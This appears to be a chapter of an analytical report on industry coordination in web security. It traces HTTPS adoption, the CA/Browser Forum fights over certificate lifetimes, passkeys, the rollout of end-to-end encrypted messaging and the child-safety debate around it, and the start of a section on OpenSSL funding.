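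Chrome got there sooner. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share climbed to between 95 and 99 percent around 2020 and has largely plateaued since. That range cannot cover every platform, because Linux was still at 84 percent in 2025. The more cautious chart description puts every platform except Linux above 90 percent by 2022, so Windows passed 90 percent two to four years ahead of the curve.

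| Date | Logistic curve, Chrome on Windows | Google's data |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 72% | 95–99% "around 2020", most platforms |
| January 2022 | 82% | Above 90% by 2022, all platforms but Linux |
| October 2025 | 93% | 95%, Windows |

For HTTPS to reach 90 percent at the start of 2020, its odds would have had to grow about two and a half times as fast after January 2017 as before. To reach 90 percent at the start of 2022, they would have had to grow about one and a half times as fast. Chrome introduced its first warnings in January 2017 and began labeling every HTTP page eighteen months later. One would expect faster growth after that January if Chrome pushed sites to switch sooner than they otherwise would have.

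It is weak evidence, though, because the curve is drawn through only two points. Rounding in the two percentages alone could put the 90 percent date anywhere from late 2023 to early 2025. Gupta's text also dates the 52 percent figure to November 2016, while his table dates it to January 2017, and using the earlier date would move the forecast to mid-2023. All of these dates still fall after 2022. Let's Encrypt and automatic hosting grew in the same years, so the curve cannot separate their effect from the effect of the warnings.

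The importance of a few large sites is another explanation. When a popular service switches to HTTPS, many page loads become encrypted at once. Between February 2016 and February 2017, the number of sites using HTTPS by default on Google's list of 100 top non-Google sites rose from 24 to 44. Felt and colleagues knew that large sites had this effect, and their forecast was more accurate than the curve's. They predicted in 2017 that desktop browsing would be largely encrypted within two years, and that smaller sites would need five more years unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough. They expected the remaining top sites to feel pressure from a changing industry standard. That pressure is closer to imitation than to a gatekeeper's order.

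By 2025 progress on Windows had nearly stopped, since most site owners who would switch to HTTPS because of labels or free certificates had already done so. The curve kept rising, so Windows was only two points above it.

### Who came last

East Asia was far behind in February 2017, when HTTPS accounted for 29 percent of page loads in Chrome on Windows in South Korea and 36 percent in Japan, compared with 63 percent in the United States and 58 percent in India. China and Iran were also near the bottom in Firefox data. Poverty does not explain the pattern, since India was ahead of Germany. The sites popular in each country do not fully explain it either, because 75 percent of South Korea's top 100 sites supported HTTPS, compared with 68 percent of India's. Felt and colleagues could only suggest possible causes, such as old infrastructure, different encryption laws or less concern about privacy.

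In 2017, less than half of Chrome's page loads on Android were encrypted, the lowest share of any platform. Phone users reached Facebook and Google through apps, so their browser traffic went to smaller sites, which were the most likely to lack HTTPS. The order had reversed by October 2025, when Android's share was above 99 percent for public sites and Linux's was the lowest.

Linux users were behind mainly because of private addresses, such as the page that configures a home router or a company's internal site. Excluding these addresses raises the HTTPS share from 84 percent to nearly 97 on Linux and from 95 to 98 on Windows. Millions of routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it, and some of the last holdouts had no practical way to comply. Chrome's new warning skips private addresses by default, and Google considers unencrypted connections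 to them less dangerous because an attacker would have to be on the same local network. When Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits to public sites, it found that many could have switched without much difficulty but had given it no attention.

### Was it fair to small sites?

The move to HTTPS was a burden for small sites, though a large company would hardly notice the work. Even when the certificate is free, someone has to spend hours installing it or repairing old pages that load images and advertisements from unencrypted addresses. Browsers flag or block such mixed content, so a half-finished move can break a site. Helme, a security researcher, thought advertising was probably one of the biggest things holding sites back. Certificates also have to be renewed. Mirian and colleagues looked at certificates that expired in late 2017 and were later renewed,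 and found that 60 percent of the smaller sites had renewed theirs only after the expiry date, when browsers were already showing visitors an error.

Companies that moved to HTTPS early reported that the problems they had feared did not appear. The technology publisher CNET had worried about speed, search ranking and advertising prices, and Justia reported from Google's 2017 developer conference that all three had improved. YouTube found that encryption reduced streaming errors. Both are large firms with engineers, and CNET was speaking at Google's event while YouTube is owned by Google, so their experience does not show that a small site, such as a village sports club's, would do as well. A small site is better served by a host that handles encryption for it, as WordPress did in 2016 when it used Let's Encrypt to encrypt all the blogs it hosted.

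Some site owners also ask why a page with nothing secret on it needs encryption. HTTPS prevents tampering as well as eavesdropping. Someone who controls the network can insert advertisements or malicious code into any unencrypted page. Attackers need only one unencrypted visit to compromise a device this way, and Thompson and colleagues note that such attacks have occurred.

The objection to the browser makers' power is harder to answer. Chrome had 59 percent of the browser market in October 2016, and Google, its owner, also ran the dominant search engine and published the adoption figures it used to justify each new step. Gupta adds a commercial motive. Browsers usually send a site the address of the page a visitor came from, which is valuable to advertisers, but they withhold it when the visitor moves from an encrypted page to an unencrypted one (he describes the rule the other way round).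 Wider use of HTTPS therefore let sites receive more of this information, and advertising brought in $67 billion of Google's $75 billion revenue in 2015. He offers no evidence that this influenced Google's decisions. His suggestion that users may have ended up less secure is also weak, because browsers sent the same information between unencrypted sites, where anyone on the network could read it.

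Google gave a year's notice of the latest change, tested it on a small share of users and left users free to continue to any site. HTTPS is an open standard and certificates can be free, so Google does not collect a fee from the sites it pushes to adopt it. But site owners had no vote on the schedule, and the warnings affected visitors unevenly. In 2017 a South Korean user would have seen them far more often than an American, so Felt and colleagues recommended checking the figures by country before changing the warnings.

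## 2011–2026: the CA/Browser Forum and the FIDO Alliance

Unlike site owners, who had no vote on Chrome's warnings, certificate authorities vote on the rules that govern them. They vote in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body made up of the companies that issue certificates and the makers of browsers and operating systems. The FIDO Alliance, another industry body, writes standards for signing in without a password. Browser makers can enforce the Forum's rules on any certificate authority that wants to stay in business, but nobody can make a website adopt the Alliance's standards.

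### DigiNotar

A browser accepts a certificate if it comes from an authority on a list built into the browser or the operating system. Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any address, so one careless authority endangers every site.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates in the names of Google, Facebook, Skype and others. Someone then used them to send people in Iran to a fake Gmail site, probably to read their mail. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that investigators found traces of the attack from 17 June, more than a month before anyone detected it, and 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names. The real number may be higher, since the intruder deleted the log files, according to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*.

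The number of victims is also uncertain. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites about 300,000 requests from Iranian addresses to check whether a certificate was still valid. IEEE Spectrum reports 300,000 compromised Gmail accounts, but one person can cause several requests, and a request does not show that anyone read the person's mail.

An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard. Because nobody could list all the false certificates, browser makers rejected every certificate DigiNotar had issued, and the company went bankrupt.

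### How a rule passes, and why it binds

The Forum adopted its first industry-wide rules, the Baseline Requirements, on 22 November 2011, less than three months after the breach became public. The breach may have sped up the work but cannot have started it, because the text members approved in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 62* (2011) was already draft 50. The rules covered identity checks, security, audits and the cancellation of bad certificates.

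Version 1.0 of the Forum's *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates*, as quoted by Packet Storm, was not mandatory for issuers until software makers adopted and enforced it. SecurityWeek reported that the Forum therefore asked browser and operating-system makers to require compliance from companies on their lists of trusted issuers.

To change the rules, a member proposes a ballot with the support of other members. At least seven days of discussion and seven days of voting follow. Issuers and software makers vote separately. To pass, a proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes, a majority of the software makers' votes and at least one yes from each group, not counting abstentions. Members then have 30 days to identify any patents they want to withhold that the new rule would require.

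Either group can therefore block a common rule. But a browser maker that loses a vote can still add the rule to its own conditions, and an issuer that ignores it will soon be selling certificates that a major browser rejects. Issuers that lose a vote have no comparable option.

### The fight over certificate lifetimes

A certificate shows that somebody controlled a domain on the day of issue. If the domain changes hands, the previous owner can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. Issuers can cancel a certificate early, but browsers do not reliably detect the cancellation. Long lifetimes also delay repairs. According to Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020), the web took three years to remove certificates signed with SHA-1, a weakened algorithm, because certificates could last that long. However, shorter lifetimes require more renewals, which creates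 more chances to miss one.

The Baseline Requirements first allowed certificates to last up to 60 months. Helme, in *Why we need to do more to reduce certificate lifetimes*, describes this as a concession to the issuer GoDaddy. The limit fell to 39 months in April 2015, and Forum members have voted on it five times since.

| Vote closed | Proposed limit | Issuers (yes–no–abstain) | Software makers (yes–no–abstain) | Result |
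|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1–24–3 | 2–2–1 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days | 24–0–3 | 5–0–1 | Passed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11–20–2 | 7–0–0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other rules | 15–4–1 | 5–0–1 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25–0–5 | 4–0–0 | Passed |

Google proposed the first cut in certificate lifetimes in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). Its representative warned that if the vote failed, the next step would be to write the limit into a browser's own conditions. Alden (2017), in *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, quoted this warning and voted no for the issuer Comodo, saying that many of its customers lacked the staff or automation to cope. The only issuer to vote yes was Let's Encrypt, whose certificates already lasted 90 days. But the threat was weak, because Microsoft and the Chinese browser maker Qihoo 360 also voted no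 and Apple abstained. Three weeks later the members agreed to a limit of 825 days, which an issuer had proposed in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017).

Google tried again in 2019. At the time, an issuer could rely on a check of who controlled an address for up to 825 days, and the resulting certificate could last another 825. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), a mistake could therefore last four and a half years. This time all seven software makers voted yes, but only 35 percent of issuers did, not counting abstentions.

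Apple then acted alone, announcing in March 2020 that its devices would trust certificates issued from 1 September only if they lasted no more than 398 days (Wilson 2020, *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*). Few site owners would buy a certificate that failed on every iPhone. Helme argued in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020* that Apple's Safari browser, with about 18 percent of the market, could enforce the limit by itself.

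Some people who agreed with the limit disliked the way Apple had introduced it. Apple had first announced it at a closed Forum meeting, so the early news coverage relied on hearsay. Doug Beattie, who works for the issuer GlobalSign, complained that Apple had not made clear whether a longer-lived certificate would merely fail or would also breach Apple's policy. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson would have preferred a decision by the Forum, but she supported following Apple because the ball was "already rolling". Mozilla asked all the issuers on its list about their plans, and every one intended to comply by September. Mozilla also planned to pursue the limit whatever the Forum decided.

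By July 2020, when the Forum voted again, the issuers had little left to decide. Seven that had opposed the 398-day limit in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) gave them a reason. Each browser maker had been adding its own conditions, and an issuer that wanted to be on every list had to work out the strictest combination. Even an unwelcome rule was easier to follow in one common text. The ballot bundled many rules together, so a yes vote did not necessarily endorse the shorter limit. The Greek issuer HARICA voted yes while calling the limit controversial in its *VOTING BEGINS* (2020).

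Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy* that the company had issued certificates above the limit after it took effect, and GoDaddy then had to account for the breach on Mozilla's public bug tracker.

In 2025 Apple proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime in stages to 47 days, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) recorded no votes against it. Zacharopoulos announced in *Results of Review Period* (2025) that the change had taken effect on 16 May, after nobody had raised a patent. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026, and it falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. By then an issuer will also have to recheck who controls an address every 10 days, so the longest time between a check and the certificate's expiry will have dropped from 796 days to 57.

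At least ten issuers that had rejected a 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes in 2017 voted for a 47-day limit in 2025, counting Comodo under its new name, Sectigo. They had learned that they could not stop the browser makers, and their business had changed. Sectigo, which endorsed the ballot, sells software that renews certificates automatically, as its *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* (2025) shows. SSL.com tells customers in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020* that their annual terms and bills stay the same, so shorter certificates do not reduce its revenue.

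The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained. In its voting statement, quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that sites unable to automate renewal might go back to unencrypted HTTP, where visitors saw only a mild warning. Sites are less likely to do so now that Chrome asks users for permission before opening HTTP sites.

### Public logs and the fall of Symantec

Audits had not stopped the DigiNotar attack, so Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system that lets outsiders watch the issuers. An issuer submits each certificate to public logs, where entries can be added but not removed. Each log returns a signed receipt, and the browser rejects certificates that come without receipts. The logs do not prevent bad certificates, but they make them hard to hide, because the owner of a web address can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

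The logs also help to enforce other rules. In the 2020 discussion of Apple's limit, Wayne Thayer, who had worked on Mozilla's certificate policy, pointed out that Firefox did not reject certificates that lasted too long. But anyone could find them in the logs, and Mozilla could then require the issuer to explain itself in public.

In 2015 Google found that staff at Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created test certificates for google.com without permission. Google made Symantec log all its new certificates. In early 2017 a researcher found more improper ones in the logs, and on 23 March Google proposed to withdraw trust from Symantec in stages. Google put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec admitted to 127 and called Google's account exaggerated. Symantec agreed that summer to sell its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert, and Chrome stopped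 trusting the last of Symantec's old certificates in October 2018.

Symantec's vote against Google's 398-day limit, a month before the proposal, is weak evidence of a motive, since 23 other issuers had voted the same way and the dispute over test certificates was already more than a year old. Symantec's size did affect how Google treated it. DigiNotar lost its trusted status at once, while Symantec's customers had about a year and a half to replace their certificates, because an immediate ban would have broken a large number of websites.

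### A forecast that failed

Gupta predicted in 2017 that Certificate Transparency and Extended Validation certificates would spread as HTTPS had. He was right about Certificate Transparency, which Chrome made compulsory for new certificates in April 2018, but wrong about Extended Validation. Before granting an Extended Validation certificate, the issuer checks that the company legally exists and has approved the request, as well as who controls the web address. These certificates cost around $599 a year, and browsers displayed the company's name in green beside the address. They made up only 5 percent of certificates in January 2015, but Gupta expected them to become the dominant kind within a couple of years.

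Instead, browser makers took the green name out of the address bar. Safari dropped it in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it elsewhere in autumn 2019. In Google's tests, people had behaved much the same without the name. The security researcher Ian Carroll had also shown that the name could mislead, by registering a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtaining a certificate that made his site look like the payments firm's.

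Gupta had noted that sellers claimed the green bar made 60 percent of shoppers feel safer, but shoppers who feel safer with the bar may still not notice when it is absent. Browsers penalised sites for lacking HTTPS but never for lacking Extended Validation. Checking a company's papers was also hard to automate, so the certificates stayed expensive.

### Two-factor login

Certificates let users verify which site they have reached. Sites also have to verify their users, usually with a password, which people reuse, forget and type into fake sites. Two-factor login adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone.

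In 1986 the security company RSA sold a key fob that displayed such codes, according to New America, and for more than 20 years mainly large organisations used them. Google offered two-factor login to business customers in 2010, after the attack from China, and to everyone in February 2011. Gupta gives dates for three services that followed.

| Service | Offered to users | Months after Google | Estimated share of users who turned it on |
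|---|---|---|---|
| Google | February 2011 | 0 | 6.4% (2015) |
| Facebook | May 2011 | 3 | No public figure |
| Dropbox | August 2012 | 18 | Under 1% (2016) |
| Twitter | May 2013 | 27 | 0.5–2% (2013) |

Dropbox introduced two-factor login within a month of a break-in to an employee's account that exposed users' email addresses, and Twitter did so three months after a hack that affected 250,000 accounts. Their own breaches therefore explain their timing better than Google's example does. Most users did not turn on two-factor login. After attackers took over the journalist Mat Honan's accounts in August 2012, nearly a quarter of a million people turned on Google's version within two days, still a tiny fraction of its users. Gupta blamed the inconvenience and doubted that two-factor login would become standard unless it got easier.

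### Passkeys

PayPal, Lenovo and several smaller security firms founded the FIDO Alliance in 2012 to replace passwords with a common standard. Google joined in April 2013 and Microsoft that December. Apple did not join until February 2020, almost seven years after Google, although its Safari browser had begun supporting the Alliance's physical security keys shortly before.

The Alliance's method, now known as a passkey, uses a pair of matching keys. When a user registers, her phone or computer creates the pair for that one site, keeps the private key and sends the site the public key. To sign in later:

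1. The site sends her browser a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device together with the site's real address, and the device looks for a passkey made for that address.
3. She unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, her face or a PIN, which the device checks without sending it to the site.
4. The device signs the challenge with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key and lets her in.

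If a user follows a link to a fake site, the device finds no passkey that matches its address. An ordinary two-factor code lacks this protection, because the user can type it into the fake site and the thief can pass it to the real one within seconds. Someone who steals the real site's database gets only public keys, which cannot open an account.

Early versions of FIDO login tied the private key to one device, so people who lost their phones could lose access to their accounts. On 5 May 2022, Apple, Google and Microsoft jointly committed to let users reach their passkeys from all their devices, and to let a phone sign them in on a nearby computer regardless of its browser or operating system. Apple released passkeys that September, and Google added them to Chrome by the end of the year.

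The Alliance said in December 2024 that more than 15 billion accounts could use passkeys, but that figure doesn't show how many did. Its October 2025 figures measure use at nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and PayPal. About a third of their accounts had a passkey, and about a quarter of sign-ins used one. Those shares are far above the 6.4 percent of Google users with two-factor login in 2015, but these companies had promoted passkeys, and the average website probably has lower rates.

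### What made agreement stick

A threat from outside the voting rules decided the outcome in the CA/Browser Forum. The issuers' veto worked in 2017, when the browser makers were divided, but failed in 2020, after Apple had shown that a single browser maker could override it. All the issuers then accepted the same September date, as one would expect if a gatekeeper had coerced them.

The FIDO Alliance had no such sanction. Apple, Google and Microsoft control the operating systems on nearly all phones and personal computers, so any one of them could have kept passkeys from becoming universal by staying out. Even together, though, they could not force a bank or a shop to accept passkeys. They could only make the standard worth adopting. A website has little reason to build a sign-in method that fails on half its customers' phones, so Apple's late arrival mattered a great deal.

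The FIDO Alliance's members shared an interest in reducing fraud, since a password stolen from one site often works at others. That interest helps explain why PayPal, which pays for some of that fraud, was a founder. It explains the timing less well, because companies had been losing money to stolen passwords for years before the alliance was founded in 2012.

### Antitrust and capture

Antitrust authorities would normally take an interest if rivals agreed to make their product expire sooner. The certificate issuers' voting record removes part of that suspicion, since they twice rejected the 398-day limit, and the CA/Browser Forum publishes its votes. American law is also harder on agreements between competitors than on decisions a firm makes alone, so Apple's 2020 rule was probably easier to defend than a joint rule by the browser makers would have been. Members of the Frontier Model Forum,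 where rival AI developers work together on safety, also have to consider this distinction between joint and individual decisions.

A stronger objection concerns the power of a few browser makers. Four companies cast all the software makers' votes in 2025. The CA/Browser Forum's *Results of Ballot CSC-31* (2025) covers a November ballot on certificates for signing software. It lists Microsoft as the only software maker that voted, so Microsoft could have stopped the ballot by voting no. Google has also run its own certificate authority since 2017, so it competes with companies it can put out of business.

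Site owners pay for the renewals but have no vote. In the 2020 discussion, Paul Walsh, who took no side on the limit, asked Mozilla to justify new costs for site owners and suggested that issuers knew best what those owners wanted. Comodo had claimed to speak for site owners in 2017. But once issuers could sell automation, none voted against the shorter limit, and the most support site owners got was TWCA's abstention.

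The worry with passkeys is that they make users dependent on a few large companies. Most people keep their passkeys in an account with Apple, Google or Microsoft, and anyone locked out of that account may lose access to many other services. Moving passkeys to a competitor was difficult at first, and the Alliance did not publish a draft format for transferring them until October 2024, more than two years after the joint commitment.

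## 2011–2026: end-to-end encrypted messaging

A company can encrypt its users' messages without a consortium, as long as both people use its app. Apple did so in October 2011, when it launched iMessage with end-to-end encryption on by default. WhatsApp finished doing the same for more than a billion users in April 2016. Messenger, which has the same owner as WhatsApp, took until December 2023. Encryption between iPhones and Android phones required an agreement between rivals and began only in May 2026.

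### What the provider can no longer read

With end-to-end encryption, the provider's server handles only scrambled text. WhatsApp's method works roughly as follows, according to a 2016 WIRED article that Citi FM republished:

1. When Ben installs the app, his phone creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to WhatsApp's server.
2. When Ana writes to Ben, her phone asks the server for Ben's public key.
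3. Her phone encrypts the message with that key and sends the result to the server.
4. The server passes it on to Ben's phone.
5. Ben's phone decrypts it with the private key.

The real system also keeps changing the keys, so that someone who steals one cannot decode old messages. Its weak point is the second step, because a dishonest server could send Ana its own key. Ana and Ben can rule this out by comparing a 60-digit code or scanning a QR code, but if they skip the check, they are trusting the server.

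With end-to-end encryption, the provider cannot scan messages for fraud or abuse images, search them on its servers, use them to choose advertisements, or hand their contents to a court. It also has to redesign ordinary features. For Messenger's sticker search, Meta had to find a way to answer searches without learning who was sending the stickers.

Some information still reaches the provider. *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (Crisan, 2023) explains that Meta sees the contents of a message if a user reports it. Encryption also does not hide metadata, such as who contacts whom and when. Ed Geraghty of Privacy International told IEEE Spectrum that metadata and behaviour can reveal a lot without the messages.

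### Who switched it on, and when

The chat system Jabber had offered end-to-end encryption for years before 2011, and by November 2014 so did 21 of the 37 apps in EFF's messaging scorecard. But most people used a few large services, which adopted it later. Most of the dates before 2017 in the table come from Gupta.

| Service | End-to-end encryption | Limits and later changes |
|---|---|---|
| iMessage | Default from October 2011 | Only between Apple devices |
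| WhatsApp | Default, in stages from November 2014 to 5 April 2016 | At first only text messages between two people on Android |
| Line | Default from October 2015 | – |
| Viber | Default from 19 April 2016 | – |
| Messenger | Opt-in from July 2016, default from December 2023 | Group chats stayed opt-in at first |
| Google Allo | Opt-in from 2016 | Google closed the app in 2019 |
| Google Messages | From 2021 between Android phones | With iPhones from May 2026, in beta |
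| Instagram | Opt-in from 2023 | Meta removed it on 8 May 2026 |
| Telegram | Opt-in only | Not available for group chats |
| QQ and WeChat | None | Encryption only between the user and the server |

Line, WhatsApp and Viber, which together had about two billion accounts, all completed the switch to default end-to-end encryption within seven months. Messenger, with 900 million users, was the largest service that did not make encryption the default at that time. QQ, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, which also owns WeChat, had 883 million users and no end-to-end encryption.

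Backups can expose messages even when a service encrypts all of them by default. Many iPhone owners back up their messages to Apple's iCloud, and the WIRED article pointed out that this undid the protection iMessage gave them.

### A free protocol

WhatsApp's co-founder Brian Acton started work on encryption in 2013, but for a while it was only a prototype that one intern was building. The project took off after Acton met Moxie Marlinspike, the pseudonymous head of Open Whisper Systems, a small group that wrote free encryption software. Marlinspike had chatted with a WhatsApp engineer at a family reunion, and about a year later he emailed the engineer to ask for an introduction. Acton said WhatsApp probably would not have introduced full encryption had he not met Marlinspike.

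Open Whisper Systems had already spent three years on what became the Signal protocol, a published method for encrypting messages even when the recipient is offline. Anyone could use its code. Marlinspike, writing as moxie0 (2014), announced the partnership in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption*, when the encryption already covered billions of messages a day. The Open Technology Fund, which spends US government money on tools against censorship, had supported his group. Meanwhile, the US Justice Department was reportedly considering taking WhatsApp to court because it could not carry out a wiretap.

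The protocol saved WhatsApp from having to design its own encryption, which is easy to get wrong, but installing the protocol still took 15 of the company's roughly 50 engineers about two years. They had to make it work on seven kinds of phone, and they missed a planned announcement in January 2016 because a video sent from a new Android phone still had to play on an old Nokia.

Later adopters could use the same code. Google's Allo and Facebook's Messenger built their encrypted options on it in 2016, and Google Messages also used the protocol. "It's what everybody does, for good reason," the cryptographer Martin Albrecht told IEEE Spectrum.

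### Why Messenger took seven years longer

WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption seven years and eight months before Messenger began to encrypt chats by default, although Facebook owned both. Facebook had the technology for Messenger by July 2016, when it introduced an encrypted option called Secret Conversations that used Open Whisper Systems' code. In *Facebook Messenger deploys Signal Protocol for end-to-end encryption*, moxie0 (2016) confirmed that Facebook had used the code properly.

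Facebook did little work on the project for about the first three years. Meta's *Building end-to-end security for Messenger* (2023) says that work began "in earnest" after Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, set out his plan in 2019. Technical difficulty can therefore explain only about the last four years of the delay.

Encrypting Messenger was harder than encrypting WhatsApp, though. WhatsApp kept messages on people's phones, and one main phone had to approve any other device. Messenger kept them on its servers, so people could log in on any computer with a password and find all their old conversations. With end-to-end encryption, a new computer has no key to those conversations, so Meta built a storage system called Labyrinth, which keeps encrypted messages on Meta's servers and the keys under the user's control. Users set up a PIN or another way to recover their messages if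 they lose a device. Meta also had to make encryption work on Facebook's website and rebuild features that had relied on its servers.

Meta has an interest in blaming engineering difficulties, but EFF also considered backups the most important detail of the new system. Albrecht wanted independent cryptographers to verify the system but did not expect Meta to let them.

Concern about child safety may have added to the delay. In 2021, Meta's head of safety announced that the change would come in 2023, after the company had previously said 2022 at the earliest, according to a Guardian report quoted in Pixel Envy's *End-to-End Encryption Will Be on by Default in Facebook Messenger*. Crisan wrote that Meta had consulted governments, academics and advocates about the risks. Neither source shows how many months this added.

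WhatsApp's founders had more freedom. According to the WIRED article, they chose encryption before Facebook agreed to buy the company in February 2014, and the change was already under way. That somewhat overstates their progress, since Open Whisper Systems joined only about three months after the deal. Facebook could have stopped the project but did not. Advertising paid for Messenger but not for WhatsApp, which may also have made Facebook slower to encrypt Messenger.

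### Did the services copy one another?

Viber turned on encryption fourteen days after WhatsApp finished its rollout, and Gupta calls the timing extraordinary. Viber said it had been working on the feature for a long time. This is plausible, because WhatsApp had needed two years and Viber had 823 million users. But WhatsApp had announced its plans 17 months earlier, so Viber's statement could be true even if it started in response to that announcement. Viber may only have brought its own announcement forward when WhatsApp finished. We would need to know when Viber's engineers began work to settle the question.

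Line finished six months before WhatsApp, though it too had time to react to the 2014 announcement.

New America describes Apple as the leader whom others quickly followed after the Snowden disclosures, and Gupta also suspects that the disclosures were a key reason. WhatsApp's first encryption prototype dates from 2013, the year of the disclosures. Acton instead said that users kept asking for encryption and that he did not want to be "in the business of observing conversations", though the users may have been asking because of Snowden. Acton admired Apple's refusal in February 2016 to unlock a killer's iPhone for the FBI, but it came too late to have influenced WhatsApp's decision.

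The clearest link between WhatsApp, Allo and Messenger is their shared code, which shows that they had a common supplier but not that they imitated one another. Marlinspike had approached WhatsApp himself, and when the integration was finished he promised to work with other messaging companies over the next year (moxie0, 2016, *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*). This looks more like normative pressure than imitation, with one committed specialist carrying the practice from firm to firm. According to New America, Google and Facebook were also under growing pressure from privacy advocates.

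### Between iPhone and Android

For years, a message from an iPhone to an Android phone went as an ordinary SMS text. Google promoted a replacement called Rich Communication Services (RCS), which it brought to American Android phones in 2019 and encrypted end to end in 2021. Apple refused to support RCS until 2024, and then supported it without end-to-end encryption. In *Apple is rolling out end-to-end encryption for iPhone to Android RCS messages*, Sims attributes the refusal to Apple's wish to keep iMessage as a reason to buy an iPhone.

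Google's encryption worked only when both people used Google Messages. In March 2025 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, published a common specification based on an open standard called Messaging Layer Security. Apple and Google began introducing it on 11 May 2026. Apple's *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) says encryption is on by default. But both people's phone carriers must support the latest version of RCS, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.5 Brings End-to-End Encryption to iPhone-Android RCS Messages* (2026).

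Carriers will also find it harder to filter out fraudulent messages, as Infosecurity Magazine's *End‑to‑End Encrypted RCS Messaging Arrives Across iPhone and Android* notes.

### The case against encryption by default

Police and prosecutors object that encryption takes away a power they have long had. Joseph DeMarco, a former federal prosecutor who represented law-enforcement groups, told WIRED that the question was what to do when a company builds a system that makes court-approved searches impossible. A Brazilian court ordered a temporary shutdown of WhatsApp because the company had not handed over messages. Brazilian police later arrested a Facebook vice president who had nothing to do with WhatsApp.

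Jan Koum, WhatsApp's other founder, answered that a way in for the police would also help hackers and other governments. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked whether American companies would have to give China the same access. Some campaigners saw blocking police access as the purpose of encryption. Seeley George (2023), in *Meta finally listens to security and rights experts*, welcomed the fact that Meta could no longer comply with subpoenas for Messenger chats.

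Koum also argued that criminals would move to other encryption tools, which are free. That is true of determined criminals, but it is a weaker defence of encryption by default. Few people change their settings, so a default also hides offenders who would never have looked for a secure app. It also protects ordinary users who would never have turned encryption on, which is a good reason for having it. When Meta said it was dropping Instagram's encrypted chats because few people had opted in, the Global Encryption Coalition replied that Meta should have turned encryption on for everyone, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* (2026).

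The child-protection case against encryption has more evidence behind it. Companies that can read messages can scan them for abuse images and send reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has run since 1998. In *Briefly*, NCMEC opposes end-to-end encryption unless companies also adopt proven ways to detect and report child sexual exploitation. When Messenger switched to end-to-end encryption, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, cited an estimate that 92 percent of Facebook's reports of abuse material would disappear.

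Incidents reported by all companies fell by about 7 million, or 19 percent, in 2024. NCMEC attributed most of the fall to Meta's encryption, according to IBTimes UK. A change in how companies file reports also contributed, according to markets.sh's *Child exploitation watchdog says Meta encryption led to sharp decrease in tips* (2025), which summarises an NBC News story. Reports also fell in Europe in a case that did not involve encryption. In December 2020 EU law began to prohibit companies from scanning messages voluntarily, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58 percent until a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. (The exemption expired in April 2026.) It is therefore reasonable to believe that Messenger's change caused a large part of the fall in 2024.

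Fewer reports do not mean less abuse, and critics complain that the abuse continues where nobody can see it. But the figures do not show how many of the missing reports would have led to a rescue or an arrest, which one would need to know to weigh the loss against the privacy of a billion users.

In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta replied that it still reports more to NCMEC than any of its peers. A company of its size could lose millions of reports and still send the most. Meta also lets users report messages and control who can contact them. These tools help a child who recognises the danger, but they don't catch two offenders exchanging images, because neither will report the other. According to MLex, Brian Levine, a computer scientist who testified against Meta, read out a 2018 internal report warning that some messages would "no longer be accessible going forward, unless user-reported".

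Help Net Security's *Meta ditches end-to-end encrypted messaging on Instagram* (2026) reports that TikTok decided in March 2026 not to encrypt direct messages end to end, arguing that doing so would make harmful activity harder to detect and could leave users less safe.

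## 2014–2026: shared funding for open-source security after Heartbleed

WhatsApp and its rivals took their encryption from a small group that gave its code away. Much of the web did the same with OpenSSL, a code library that programs use to set up HTTPS connections. OpenSSL is open source, so anyone may use, copy and change it without paying, and companies could build on it for years without anyone asking them to help maintain it.

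### Who paid for OpenSSL before 2014

*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) describes OpenSSL as almost moribund by early 2014. It had two main developers, nobody working full time, no policy for handling reported flaws and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. Yet it was the default encryption library on Android, and more than a billion Android devices shipped that year.

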